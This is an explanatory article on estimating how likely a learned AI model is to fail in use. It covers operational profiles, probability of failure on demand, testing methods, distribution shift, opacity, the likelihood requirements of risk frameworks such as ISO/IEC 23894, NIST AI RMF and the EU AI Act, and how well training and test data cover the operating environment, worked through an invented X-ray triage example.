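# Estimating how likely an AI model is to fail in use: data coverage, model complexity and opacity

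## What the likelihood of failure means for a learned model

Safety engineers define the risk of using an AI model by how likely it is to fail and how bad a failure would be. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. Many assessors give each a number and multiply the two. A doctor can usually say what happens to a patient whose collapsed lung goes unnoticed, but it is much harder to say how often a particular piece of software will overlook one, especially if nobody wrote the rules it follows.

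A failure here is an output or action that does not meet a stated requirement, whether or not it hurts anyone. The requirement has to be stated first because the same output can meet one requirement and fail another. A chatbot that declines to answer a medical question has failed if its owner wants every customer to get an answer, but not if the owner wants it to give no medical advice. The likelihood of a stated failure or harm is its probability, either per use or over a period such as a year.

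### Training, testing and deployment

Most AI models in use today learn from data. Such a model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the model's answers on many examples with the right ones and adjusts the parameters until the answers improve. To build a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, the developer would collect old X-rays, ask radiologists to label each one, and run the algorithm until the model's labels mostly agree with theirs, without anyone writing down what a collapsed lung looks like.

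Next, the developer tests the finished model on labelled X-rays that were not used in training (otherwise the test would partly measure what the model had memorized) and counts the mistakes. Deployment begins when a hospital starts using the model on its patients. Their X-rays come without labels, from whatever scanners and wards the hospital has. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through the same stages, but nobody can list in advance all the tasks people will use them for.

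Assessors of ordinary software can rely on its specification, because an engineer can check each part of the program against the line that requires it. In machine learning, according to ISO/IEC, the choice of training data replaces the specification, so there are no separate statements to trace a behaviour back to. As a result, the report says, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." It adds that the model probably learns what is in the data, but not always perfectly.

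### Four numbers that people confuse

Suppose the X-ray model is finished. (The model, the hospital and all their figures are invented.) "How likely it is to be wrong" could refer to at least four different numbers.

One is the model's own confidence score. For every X-ray, the model outputs a number between 0 and 1, displayed as, say, "collapsed lung: 0.93". The score applies only to that image and is a product of the same training as the rest of the model. The model can misread an unfamiliar kind of image and still give a very high score. Statisticians have developed better measures of uncertainty for individual inputs, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* that these also apply only to single inputs and do not capture how reliable the model is in operation.

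The error rate on a test set, by contrast, is a plain count. The developer tested the model on 1,000 X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, and the model missed 35, a miss rate of 3.5%. Strictly, that rate describes only those 1,000 images. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, therefore distinguishes two figures. In ExecutiveGov's summary, "benchmark accuracy" covers a fixed set of test questions, while "generalized accuracy" is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. (A benchmark is a standardised test that many developers share.) Even the second figure may not apply to a particular hospital, because its X-rays may not be much like the ones in the test. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that a benchmark has to capture enough of the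 structure of the deployment setting to predict performance there.

The assessor wants to know the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the model fails on a demand drawn at random from real use. A demand is one occasion on which the model is called on to do its task. Engineers set targets in this form long before machine learning, mostly for safety systems that act only when something goes wrong. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the requirement for the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station as one failure in a thousand demands. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao et al., 2021) adapts the measure to models that sort images and other inputs into classes.

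The probability of harm is the probability of failure multiplied by the chance that a failure hurts someone. A model's failure to spot a collapsed lung does no damage if a radiologist opens the same image ten minutes later and sees it. The chance that a failure causes harm therefore depends on the radiologist, the ward and the patient as much as on the model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a system which fails often, but always into a harmless state, is safe but unreliable, while one that rarely fails can still be unsafe if those failures are catastrophic. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that most public attempts to estimate AI risk stop at measuring what a model can do. They regard such scores as inputs to a risk estimate, which also requires working out the steps that lead from the model to the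 harm.

### Why a deterministic model has a failure probability

Many models are deterministic, so they give the same answer each time they are fed the same X-ray. This raises the question of how probability applies to their failures. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, report that people new to the subject often ask this about ordinary software. Software does not wear out like a bearing. A program with no faults never fails, and one with faults fails every time the triggering circumstances recur.

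Their answer is that the fault is deterministic, but users experience a stream of inputs that only occasionally hits a fault. The assessor doesn't know which inputs make the program fail or which inputs will arrive tomorrow. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls the first epistemic uncertainty (incomplete knowledge of the system) and the second aleatory uncertainty (chance in which inputs the system will receive). If the X-ray model missed every collapsed lung in patients with a chest drain, its failures would be perfectly regular, but whether the next patient has a chest drain would still be, as far as the assessor can tell, a matter of chance.

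Littlewood and Strigini remark in passing that anyone who knew the failing inputs could use that knowledge to fix the fault. This is less true of learned models, because the usual repair is to add training data and train again, and ISO/IEC warns that data added to reduce one risk can also affect the measures already in place against others. A known weakness may therefore stay in the model for some time, and the assessor needs a probability for it as well. Chatbots also add some real randomness, because most choose their words partly by chance, so the same question can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time.

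### The formula, and why users get different failure rates

Zhao writes the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as a sum. In slightly simpler notation it is:

PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here x is a demand, and P(x) is how often it occurs in real use, as a share of all demands. F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it does not. Σ means that the products are summed over every possible demand. The complete set of P(x) values is called the operational profile, a term from software engineering. Zhao's version follows an industrial safety standard and counts only dangerous failures, but the arithmetic is the same for any defined failure. This version also assumes that whoever judges the outputs never makes a mistake, which is generous for X-rays because the "right" answer is a radiologist's label, which can be wrong.

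No one can list every possible X-ray, so in practice the assessor groups demands that share conditions, such as the type of scanner, into strata. P is then the share of real use that falls into a stratum, and F is the fraction of that stratum's demands on which the model fails, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

A coarse grouping of inputs can hide large differences in how often a model fails. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older language model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Someone drawing up an operational profile would probably have counted those prompts as the same demand. However, the experiments do not show how often real users use the formats that lower accuracy, so the 76-point difference cannot be included in a calculation of the model's overall likelihood of failure.

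The P values in the formula depend on the user. Suppose a program reads contracts and fails on handwritten pages but no others. It would have a failure probability of 0.1% at a law firm where one page in a thousand is handwritten. The same version would have a failure probability of 50% at an archive where half the pages are handwritten. This is why Zhao calls reliability user-specific. Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure, which changes F.

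Before today's AI existed, Littlewood called it a truism that the reliability of an operating system can differ greatly from one site to another, and cautioned that the methods of the time could not predict reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on two sets of reading questions. It got 90.9% right on BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. They then varied the assumed mix of the two. Weighting the raw scores by the mix gives a failure rate of about 13% for a user whose questions are nine-tenths of the BoolQ kind, and about 41% with the proportions reversed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same sets, so the same reversal raises its failure rate only from about 11% to about 15%. The researchers'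 full statistical analysis, which also accounts for uncertainty in the scores, has the same pattern. They invented the mixes for the experiment, so these are not the failure rates of actual users. But the comparison suggests that the operational profile deserves the most effort when a model is much better at some things than at others.

People run into the same problem when they choose a model by its average score. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) describes someone who wants a chemistry tutor, picks a model by its overall result on MMLU, a test that spans 57 subjects, and then finds that it is weak at chemistry. According to the paper, averages help identify good models but cannot show how well a model will do for one person's purposes.

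### Tests that find faults and tests that estimate how often they strike

If the operational profile matters this much, a lot of testing has little bearing on the likelihood of failure. Zhao distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. In debug testing, engineers deliberately pick hard, odd or suspicious cases to find failures and repair their causes. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in use and ask whether it fails rarely enough. Zhao compares the two to driving lessons, where an instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, and a driving examination, where an examiner checks how the learner drives under roughly everyday conditions.

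The classic evidence for keeping them apart comes from Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. Adams grouped the faults by how long each would take, on average, to appear, in a table that Littlewood reprints. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the rarest class, where each appeared on average once every 60,000 months, or about 5,000 years. Around 1% of the faults or fewer were in the most troublesome class, where each appeared about every 19 months.

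In Zhao's illustrative example, removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year (100 divided by 5,000). Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2 failures a year, ten times as many for a hundredth of the repairs. The example shows that a system with many faults can be more reliable than one with few, if its faults rarely cause failures.

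A neural network does not have separate faults that one could count as Adams did, so the result applies only by analogy. The analogy seems good enough to explain the most common mistake, which is to treat failures on deliberately hard tests as a measure of how often the model will fail in use. A team that spends a month attacking a chatbot and collects a hundred bizarre failures learns what can go wrong, and perhaps how bad it could get, but not how often an ordinary customer will see any of those failures. Similarly, a low score on a benchmark of deliberately difficult questions does not imply a high failure rate in daily use. Zhao places such benchmarks closer to debug testing.

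Tests designed to find faults can also help estimate how often a model will fail in use. Testers can include failure-prone cases more often than they occur in real use, then weight the results to match the real frequencies. To do this, they must know how they chose the cases and include at least some from every part of real use, because weighting cannot make up for missing data.

The frequencies don't help when an attacker chooses the inputs, because a fault that ordinary use would uncover once in 5,000 years can then come up within an afternoon. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

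### Changed conditions and closed boxes

An estimate of P and F holds for the conditions under which it was made. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use, and it has two main forms.

In the first case, the inputs change. ISO/IEC calls this data drift and gives examples such as a replacement sensor, different lighting or a new season. It also counts badly chosen training data as a cause, so a model can have data drift from its first day. In the formula, changed inputs alter P, and they may include demands for which nobody has estimated F.

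In the other form, known as concept drift, the relation between the input and the right answer changes. For example, suppose a model uses a distance sensor to check whether a worker is standing far enough from a machine, and the factory then speeds the machine up. The sensor readings look the same as before and the model gives the same answers, but a distance that used to be safe no longer is. F has gone up even though P has not changed.

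Opacity is the degree to which people cannot tell from a model's structure why it produces an output. It makes it hard for an assessor to look inside a model and work out where it will fail. Touzet and colleagues mention both sources of opacity, secrecy and complexity. Secrecy affects outside researchers, who often have no access to a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. Complexity affects the developer as well, because nobody designed the parts of a modern AI model one by one. Instead, an optimisation procedure fitted billions of numbers to data. A developer can end the secrecy by handing over the weights, but a hospital that receives them still cannot interpret them. Whether the cause is secrecy or complexity, engineers call such a model a black box, meaning that people can judge it only by its inputs and outputs.

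Coverage is whether each relevant condition of use appears in the data often enough to learn from or test on. It determines how well the assessor can know the failure rate, F, for each stratum. The other way to find F is to examine how the model works, which opacity prevents. Opacity therefore makes the assessor less sure of F, but it does not indicate whether F is high or low.

### The X-ray example in numbers

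The invented X-ray model is a triage tool that flags images showing a collapsed lung so that a radiologist looks at them first. A demand is one X-ray that shows a collapsed lung, and a failure is a missed case. A false alarm would break a different requirement and have its own rate. The developer tested the model on 1,000 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, divided into four strata. The last column gives the share of each stratum that the hospital expects among its own cases.

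| Stratum | Collapsed lungs in the test | Missed by the model | Expected share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, fixed scanner | 800 | 16 | 50% |
| Adults, portable scanner on a ward | 150 | 9 | 30% |
| Adults, portable scanner in intensive care | 45 | 9 | 15% |
| Children, any scanner | 5 | 1 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 35 | 100% |

The developer reports an overall miss rate of 3.5%, measured on test data with the same mix of strata as the training data. The hospital sees about 2,000 X-rays with a collapsed lung a year, and only half of them come from the fixed scanner that supplied most of the developer's images.

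## What risk frameworks require an assessor to estimate

A hospital that wants to turn those miss rates into a risk assessment can follow one of several published frameworks. Nearly all of them describe much the same process, in which the assessor sets criteria, works out what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each problem would be, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and repeats the assessment as things change. The frameworks differ on whether the likelihood has to be a number, where they consider the model's data and opacity, and how much guidance on method they give.

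ISO 31000 is the general standard for managing risk in any organisation. ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), supplements it for AI, keeping its clauses and adding comments where AI makes a difference. The editor of ISO/IEC 23894 told a workshop that it is guidance only, with no requirements and no basis for certification (Deussen, 2022, *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894*). NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the American counterpart, is also voluntary. It groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST is now revising it.

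Other rules have more authority. The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, and European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18228, to help providers meet them. Medical device makers already use ISO 14971. Bank supervisors have long issued guidance on the risks of relying on models.

### Whose risk the assessor is estimating

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. Product-safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, following ISO/IEC Guide 51. ISO 14971 uses the same definition, according to *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), a paper from a German institute for occupational safety. The EU AI Act's wording is almost the same, and *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), written while the Act was still a proposal, finds that the Act's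 whole risk management process seems to follow Guide 51. *Framing Risk* (2023), the chapter of NIST's framework that sets out its terms, combines elements of both definitions by measuring risk as an event's probability together with the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. A note in ISO/IEC 23894 warns that these differences often confuse people trying to follow a standard.

The choice of definition affects which likelihood the assessor estimates. Deussen described ISO/IEC 23894 as dealing with risks to the organisation and treating effects on individuals and society as part of those risks. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and states that it is not for managing risks that organisations face.

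Suppose the X-ray model misses a collapsed lung and the patient gets worse, but nobody connects this with the software. Under the product-safety definition, harm has occurred and the assessor should count it. If the relevant entry in the hospital's own list of risks is "compensation claim", the same event may never count. A hospital could therefore accurately report a high likelihood under one framework and a low one under the other.

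### Whether the likelihood has to be a number

ISO 31000 lets the organisation choose the form of the estimate. In Deussen's summary, the organisation sets its risk criteria before the assessment starts, including how it will define and measure likelihood, take time into account and determine the level of risk. It then assesses the likelihood itself during risk analysis. Under this guidance, one hospital could measure likelihood in missed cases per thousand, while another could use a five-word scale from "rare" to "frequent".

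NIST also accepts either form. Its framework calls for measuring performance "qualitatively or quantitatively" under conditions similar to deployment, and for prioritising risks by impact, likelihood and available resources. An organisation can leave a risk unmeasured, by choice or necessity, as long as it documents the risk. NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. Readers can easily mistake a blank entry in an assessment for a low risk.

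ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, has a similar provision. The manufacturer records the scale it uses for probability, in words or numbers, and lists the possible consequences instead if it cannot estimate the probability of harm. Some manufacturers then assume that the software will fail and focus on what would follow the failure. A newer document, ISO/TS 24971-2, gives guidance on applying the standard to devices that use machine learning.

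The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a probability. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. For the X-ray model, a threshold might be a miss rate of no more than 5%. The Act doesn't set a figure for this limit. The limit also covers only failures, so estimating harm would require working out what happens after a miss.

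Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) found in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the EU had presented no specific method for calculating risk, either in the impact assessment that accompanied the original proposal or in the Commission's more recent guidelines. The legal definition of risk mentions a "combination" of probability and severity, and they consider all three words open to interpretation.

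An assessor who estimates a probability has to decide which event it refers to. Suppose that one use in 10,000 of a system causes a serious injury, and a hospital uses the system 2,000 times a year. The likelihood of injury is 0.01% per use, but the likelihood of at least one injury during the year is about 18% if the uses are independent. Both figures are correct, but a person justifying the purchase would probably prefer to quote the smaller one. Gasiola and colleagues make the same point about social media, where a single post does very little to a user's mental health but the effects of many posts can add up.

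If an assessor estimates probability by counting past events, a harm that has never appeared in the data gets a probability of zero, and so does the risk. Gasiola and colleagues observe that this rewards a provider for collecting as little data as possible. The developer of the invented X-ray model tested it on only five X-rays of children, and it missed one. If it had happened to get that one right, a simple count would have put its failure rate on children at zero. This method is crude, and few statisticians would report the zero without an upper limit. But someone must again choose whether to base a decision on the upper limit, the lower limit or something between them, and the definition in the Act does not specify which.

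Picking whichever interpretation suits the provider has been called "risk hacking". One proposed remedy is to require estimates under several interpretations, since no single one fits every case. That seems sensible for the choice between per-use and per-year figures, because reporting both takes only a little arithmetic. It would help less with a harm that nobody has data on.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act considers severity first instead of multiplying it by probability, which can make a catastrophic but very unlikely harm look minor. The Act prohibits some uses, such as live facial recognition by police in public places, because of their effect on people's rights, although there are exceptions. Its list of high-risk uses also reflects how serious the effects could be, and a low probability of harm matters mainly afterwards, when a provider argues that its own system does not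 belong on the list. This interpretation is not settled law. If it is right, an assessor needs to put real effort into estimating likelihood only once the possible harm is serious enough.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in products that EU law already regulates. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Gasiola and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still referred to the Act as not yet fully applicable.

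### Where the data come in

NIST begins its list of ways AI differs from ordinary software with data. The data used to build a system may not properly represent the setting or the intended use, and the right answers may be unavailable or may not exist. Later in the list, NIST adds that a dataset can become detached from its original context or go out of date.

Article 10 of the AI Act makes the same concern a legal requirement. The data used to train and test a high-risk system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, all in view of the system's intended purpose. The provider must also take account of the particular setting in which people will use the system, including its geography. In the X-ray example, adults on a fixed scanner make up 80% of the developer's test images but 50% of the hospital's expected cases, and the Act gives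 no figure for deciding whether that gap of 30 percentage points is too large.

How representative the test data are depends heavily on how the provider words the intended purpose. If the instructions restrict the X-ray tool to adults on fixed scanners, 800 of the 1,000 test images match that purpose fully and the other 200 become irrelevant. The developer has improved representativeness without collecting any more images. This approach has limits, because both Article 9 and CEN-CENELEC's draft also require providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the draft defines as use outside the intended purpose that can result from foreseeable human behaviour. Staff in a hospital with portable scanners will probably try the tool on portable images eventually, whatever the instructions say.

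Unlike the legal test, ISO/IEC 23894 covers how people actually use the system. It advises developers to track further uses of their systems, and users to keep records throughout a system's lifetime. These records would supply P, the frequency of each kind of demand, in the formula for the probability of failure on demand. The standard also acknowledges that historical information on AI can be limited, and that contracts or intellectual property may prevent a developer from finding out what its customers do. The organisation should note such restrictions in its risk process.

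Often no one party has all the information. NIST notes that a system's developer frequently does not know how others may use it, and those deploying it may not realise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. The hospital knows how many of its patients are in intensive care, while the developer knows how often the model missed collapsed lungs in such patients. Unless they exchange these figures, neither can calculate a failure rate for this hospital. NIST's framework requires documentation of how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which the technology was developed, which the hospital could request.

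### Where complexity and opacity come in

An annex to ISO/IEC 23894 lists sources of risk. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, an overview from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), names seven of them: a complex environment, a lack of transparency and explainability, the degree of automation, problems specific to machine learning, hardware faults, problems in the system's life cycle, and immature technology.

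The complexity on this list is that of the system's environment, not of the model. An enormous model that sorts parcels in a warehouse may have a simple environment, while a small model that controls a vehicle in city traffic has a very complex one. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* explains that this matters for safety because the boundaries of complex environments often cannot be completely defined. An assessor then cannot be sure of having listed all the strata, let alone tested them.

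NIST lists the scale and complexity of the AI system itself among the risks of AI, noting that many systems contain billions or even trillions of decision points. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the European edition of the ISO/IEC guidance with its text unchanged, gives complexity, lack of transparency and unpredictability as reasons to examine each AI project closely, in addition to managing risk across the organisation. Two assessors can therefore both rate complexity as high and mean quite different things.

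Opacity's place in these frameworks is even less certain. ISO/IEC 23894 lists a lack of transparency as a source of risk in one annex and transparency as an objective in another. NIST discusses opacity under measurement, because "inscrutability" makes risks harder to assess. It attributes inscrutability to systems that people cannot interpret, poor documentation and uncertainties inherent in the system, and better documentation would fix only the second of these.

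These approaches are compatible, because opacity makes the assessor less sure of the failure rate and can also leave real failures in place. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* notes that when people cannot follow how a very complex model reaches its decisions, they struggle to identify the faulty parts. A radiologist who sees only "no collapsed lung", with no indication of what the model looked at, may also be less likely to notice that the result is wrong, which would increase the probability of harm even if the model's miss rate stayed the same.

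NIST's list of differences from ordinary software mixes reasons a model may fail more often with reasons its failure rate is hard to discover. Unrepresentative or stale data can make a model fail more often. Underdeveloped testing standards, and the difficulty of deciding what to test, make it harder to discover how often it fails. Pre-trained models, which a developer buys or downloads and then adapts, can improve performance but also increase statistical uncertainty. The list works well as a set of reminders, but a scorecard with one point for each item that applied would combine the two kinds of reasons, and the total would be hard to interpret.

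### How bank supervisors separate weaknesses from stakes

Banks have used models for decades to price loans and estimate losses, and their supervisors organize these factors more neatly. The 2011 US guidance SR 11-7 lists four things that increase model risk: greater complexity, more uncertainty about inputs and assumptions, broader use and a larger potential impact. Complexity and uncertain inputs are weaknesses of the model, while breadth of use and impact depend on what the bank does with it and would be the same for any other model used the same way.

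SR 26-2 replaced that guidance in April 2026. It keeps the principle that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity, and it treats the importance of the model's use separately. It does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), so it gives a bank no method for rating its customer service chatbot. Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, has financial institutions rate a model's vulnerabilities together with the materiality of its impact, meaning how much depends on the model being right.

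Suppose a bank trains a neural network to decide which customers receive a leaflet about savings accounts. The model is opaque and nobody has tested it on customers under 25, but a mistake costs only the price of a stamp, so the bank gives it a single overall rating of "low risk". Two years later, another department finds the approved model and starts using it to screen mortgage applications. The rating was low because the leaflets did not matter, and it did not reflect how good the model was. If the bank had rated vulnerability and materiality separately, as "high vulnerability, low materiality", the mortgage department would have had some warning.

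A hospital could do the same with the X-ray tool. The limited data on children would count as a vulnerability, and the stakes would depend on how long an unflagged image would wait for a radiologist.

A vulnerability rating ranks models on a scale that the bank drew up itself. It is not a failure probability, and a model rated "high" does not necessarily fail more often than one rated "medium". *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* points out that models simple enough for people to interpret are often less accurate than more complex ones. A complex model may therefore have a higher vulnerability rating and a lower failure rate than the simple one it replaced. When a bank raises a model's vulnerability rating because the model is complex, the rating partly reflects how hard the model is to check.

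### How much method the frameworks supply

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to IEC 31010, a general standard that catalogues risk assessment techniques, including fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works backwards from an accident through the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree works forwards from one failure through what might happen next. In both, the assessor can attach a probability to each branch and calculate the probability of the outcome.

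An event tree for the X-ray model would begin with a missed lung. The next branch would be whether a radiologist opens the image soon anyway, and the one after that whether the patient deteriorates in the meantime. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* uses a similar breakdown from machine safety, into exposure to the hazard, occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The hospital can probably estimate how quickly its radiologists work, but the tree also needs the probability of the miss itself, and the technique provides no way to get that for a learned model. For a valve or a relay, an engineer could often look up a failure rate based on long experience with similar parts.

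References from one framework to another do not supply a method for estimating likelihood. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the tasks in Article 9 with clauses of existing standards, and for risk analysis it lists ISO/IEC 23894 among others. Under ISO/IEC 23894, the organisation decides how to measure likelihood, and the whole clause on risk analysis, which also covers consequences, takes up less than two pages. NIST has published a table matching its own functions to clauses of the same standard, which helps an organisation that uses both but adds no method.

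The European draft is more specific to products. CEN-CENELEC released it for comment in May 2026, warning that it could change and should not yet be referred to as a European Standard. Separate clauses cover estimating risk, testing (including in real-world conditions) and collecting information after release. Providers would have to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels, and its introduction allows for other standards or regulations to require particular methods. Leaving the levels open has a practical justification, since the same document has to cover both exam-marking software and surgical robots, but it also means that two providers of the same kind of product could set different limits.

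NIST may offer more help with testing. Its risk framework calls for systematic testing and evaluation, and in August 2026 it published a draft on how to organise this, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, with comments open until October. Such help is needed because, as NIST acknowledges in its chapter on risk, there is no consensus on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risk. The ISO/IEC technical report on functional safety also helps in part. It sorts AI technologies into classes by how far existing safety standards can deal with them, but these classes don't give a likelihood of failure.

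| Framework | Form of the likelihood | Where data and opacity enter | Method for reaching a likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Number or rating, as the organisation decides | In a list of risk sources | A process; techniques in IEC 31010 |
| NIST AI RMF | Number, rating or a documented gap | Differences from ordinary software; obstacles to measurement | Outcomes to achieve; testing draft in progress |
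| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 10 | An estimate of risk, and test thresholds | "Sufficiently representative" data; transparency has its own article | No official calculation |
| prEN 18228 (draft) | Probability of harm, combined with severity | Among the system's risk-related characteristics | A process with a clause on estimation; no acceptable level |
| ISO 14971 with ISO/TS 24971-2 | Number or rating; consequences alone if neither is possible | In the guidance on machine learning | A process; the manufacturer chooses the scale |
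| SR 26-2 (US banks) | Judgement of inherent risk | Complexity raises inherent risk | Principles; generative and agentic AI excluded |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Rating | As vulnerabilities of the model | Two dimensions to rate; the institution sets the scale |

The frameworks name factors that make failure more likely or harder to predict, but mostly leave the assessor to convert them into a likelihood. The techniques in IEC 31010 are the main exception, but they require a failure rate for the model as an input. In the X-ray example, 45 of the 1,000 test images (4.5%) came from intensive care, where the hospital expects 15% of its cases. An assessor following almost any of these documents would record that as a concern, but would have to estimate without the document's help how many more cases the model will miss as a result.

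## Measuring how well the data cover the operating environment

The hospital can examine that concern about intensive care by measuring how well the data cover the operating environment, which is the range of conditions in which people will use the model. An assessor first describes these conditions and estimates how often each occurs. The assessor then counts the data for each condition, measures the mismatch and looks for conditions that nobody listed. This doesn't require access to the inside of the model, so it also works for a black box. It shows where there is little evidence, but only test results can show how often the model fails there.

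### Listing the conditions and how often they occur

An operational design domain is a formal description of the operating environment. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) defines one for an experimental neural network that issues climb or descend instructions to a pilot when another aircraft comes too close. The description is short because the network has few inputs: the height difference between the aircraft, how fast each is climbing, and the seconds left before they pass. It gives a range for each input, such as up to 2,800 feet above or below for the height difference.

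An X-ray model's inputs are just the brightness of each pixel, so nobody can write such a list by looking at them. The hospital's table uses age, scanner and ward, but chest drains, breathing tubes and patients who can't sit upright might matter just as much. ISO/IEC's technical report on functional safety suggests that the developer identify what could go wrong, then check that the dataset contains data corresponding to each risk. The report also advises defining the limits of the operating environment as precisely as possible, either by the inputs that can occur or by a profile of real use.

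Stefani and colleagues rank real-world data as the best source for the frequencies, followed by simulation, an assumption based on physics, and expert judgement. If none is available, the engineer marks the condition as undefined. The hospital can use real-world data because it can count its own cases. It doesn't have to send the developer any patient images, since *Data Quality Assessment* (2024) notes that summary statistics are often enough to judge whether one dataset resembles another.

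The counts can also be wrong, because the hospital's records include only the collapsed lungs that someone found. If doctors miss them more often in intensive care, where the images are harder to read, the true share of collapsed lungs that occur there is higher than the 15% in the table.

### Four questions to ask of the data

ISO/IEC's technical report sets out four criteria for data used to train and test a safety-related model. They are easiest to understand with one hazard in mind, such as the hypothetical X-ray model missing a collapsed lung in an intensive care patient.

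- **Is every hazardous scenario in the data?** The developer writes down the attributes that define each scenario and looks for matching images. Intensive care passes, with 45.
- **Do the test data include the reasonable variations of that scenario?** The 45 images might all show patients without a chest drain. The report recommends checking how other attributes are distributed within each scenario, to catch a bias that nobody intended.
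- **Are there enough cases, and are they diverse enough?** The answer depends partly on how low the probability of failure has to be. With five images of children, one more miss would have doubled the measured miss rate from 20% to 40%.
- **Do the results stay the same under small changes?** If a radiologist would give the same answer after a slight rotation or a change in brightness, the model should too. Testers can make such changes automatically, without any new patients.

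The report's third criterion calls for "complete coverage of the possible states of the system after training". No one can achieve this for a neural network that accepts any image, and the report states elsewhere that testing all outcomes is infeasible. The criterion seems more useful as a prompt for developers to justify the amount of data than as a test they could pass.

Passing all four would not rule out failure. The report warns that even a well-designed dataset does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour. A developer could add 500 images of children and find that the model still misses a fifth of collapsed lungs in children. The data would then cover children well, and the assessor would know the miss rate much more precisely, but the rate would be no lower.

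### When matching the mix and covering rare cases conflict

People use "representative" for two different properties of a dataset. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) distinguish a miniature, in which every group has the same share as in the population, from coverage, in which every relevant group appears but the shares needn't match. Among 108 papers that introduced datasets at a large machine learning conference in 2021, they found the coverage idea in 61% and the miniature idea in 14%.

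A dataset that reproduces the operating environment in miniature contains few rare cases. In the interview study *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), a product owner who works with vehicle data says a team can examine 10,000 crashes and think it understands crashes, while "lacking the 10% most important crashes, which is 95% of the fatal accidents". Collecting more data in the same way adds rare cases only slowly. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of driving as full of common scenes, with dangerous ones occurring only sparsely, and proposes that the car itself select what to record.

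The hospital would face the same delay. Children make up 5% of its 2,000 cases a year, so it would need two years to collect 200 children's cases. The developer could get these sooner from a children's hospital, but the dataset would then contain far too many children to be a miniature of this hospital's cases.

This conflict is manageable because training and testing don't need the same mix of cases. For training, extra images of rare cases are often worthwhile. According to ISO/IEC's report, reinforcing a model with common examples can steer it away from less frequent but real behaviour. But too many rare cases can also cause problems. If half the training images show a collapsed lung when only a few in a hundred do in practice, the model may learn to predict one too often and raise more false alarms.

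Test data should match the hospital's mix of patients if the tester wants to use the overall failure rate without adjusting it. Including extra cases from a rare group, such as children, gives a better estimate for that group, but the tester then has to weight the results to get the overall rate. ISO/IEC's report mentions removing real data as one way to rebalance a dataset. Doing this to a test set could distort a mix that already matched the hospital's, unless the tester kept a record of what was removed.

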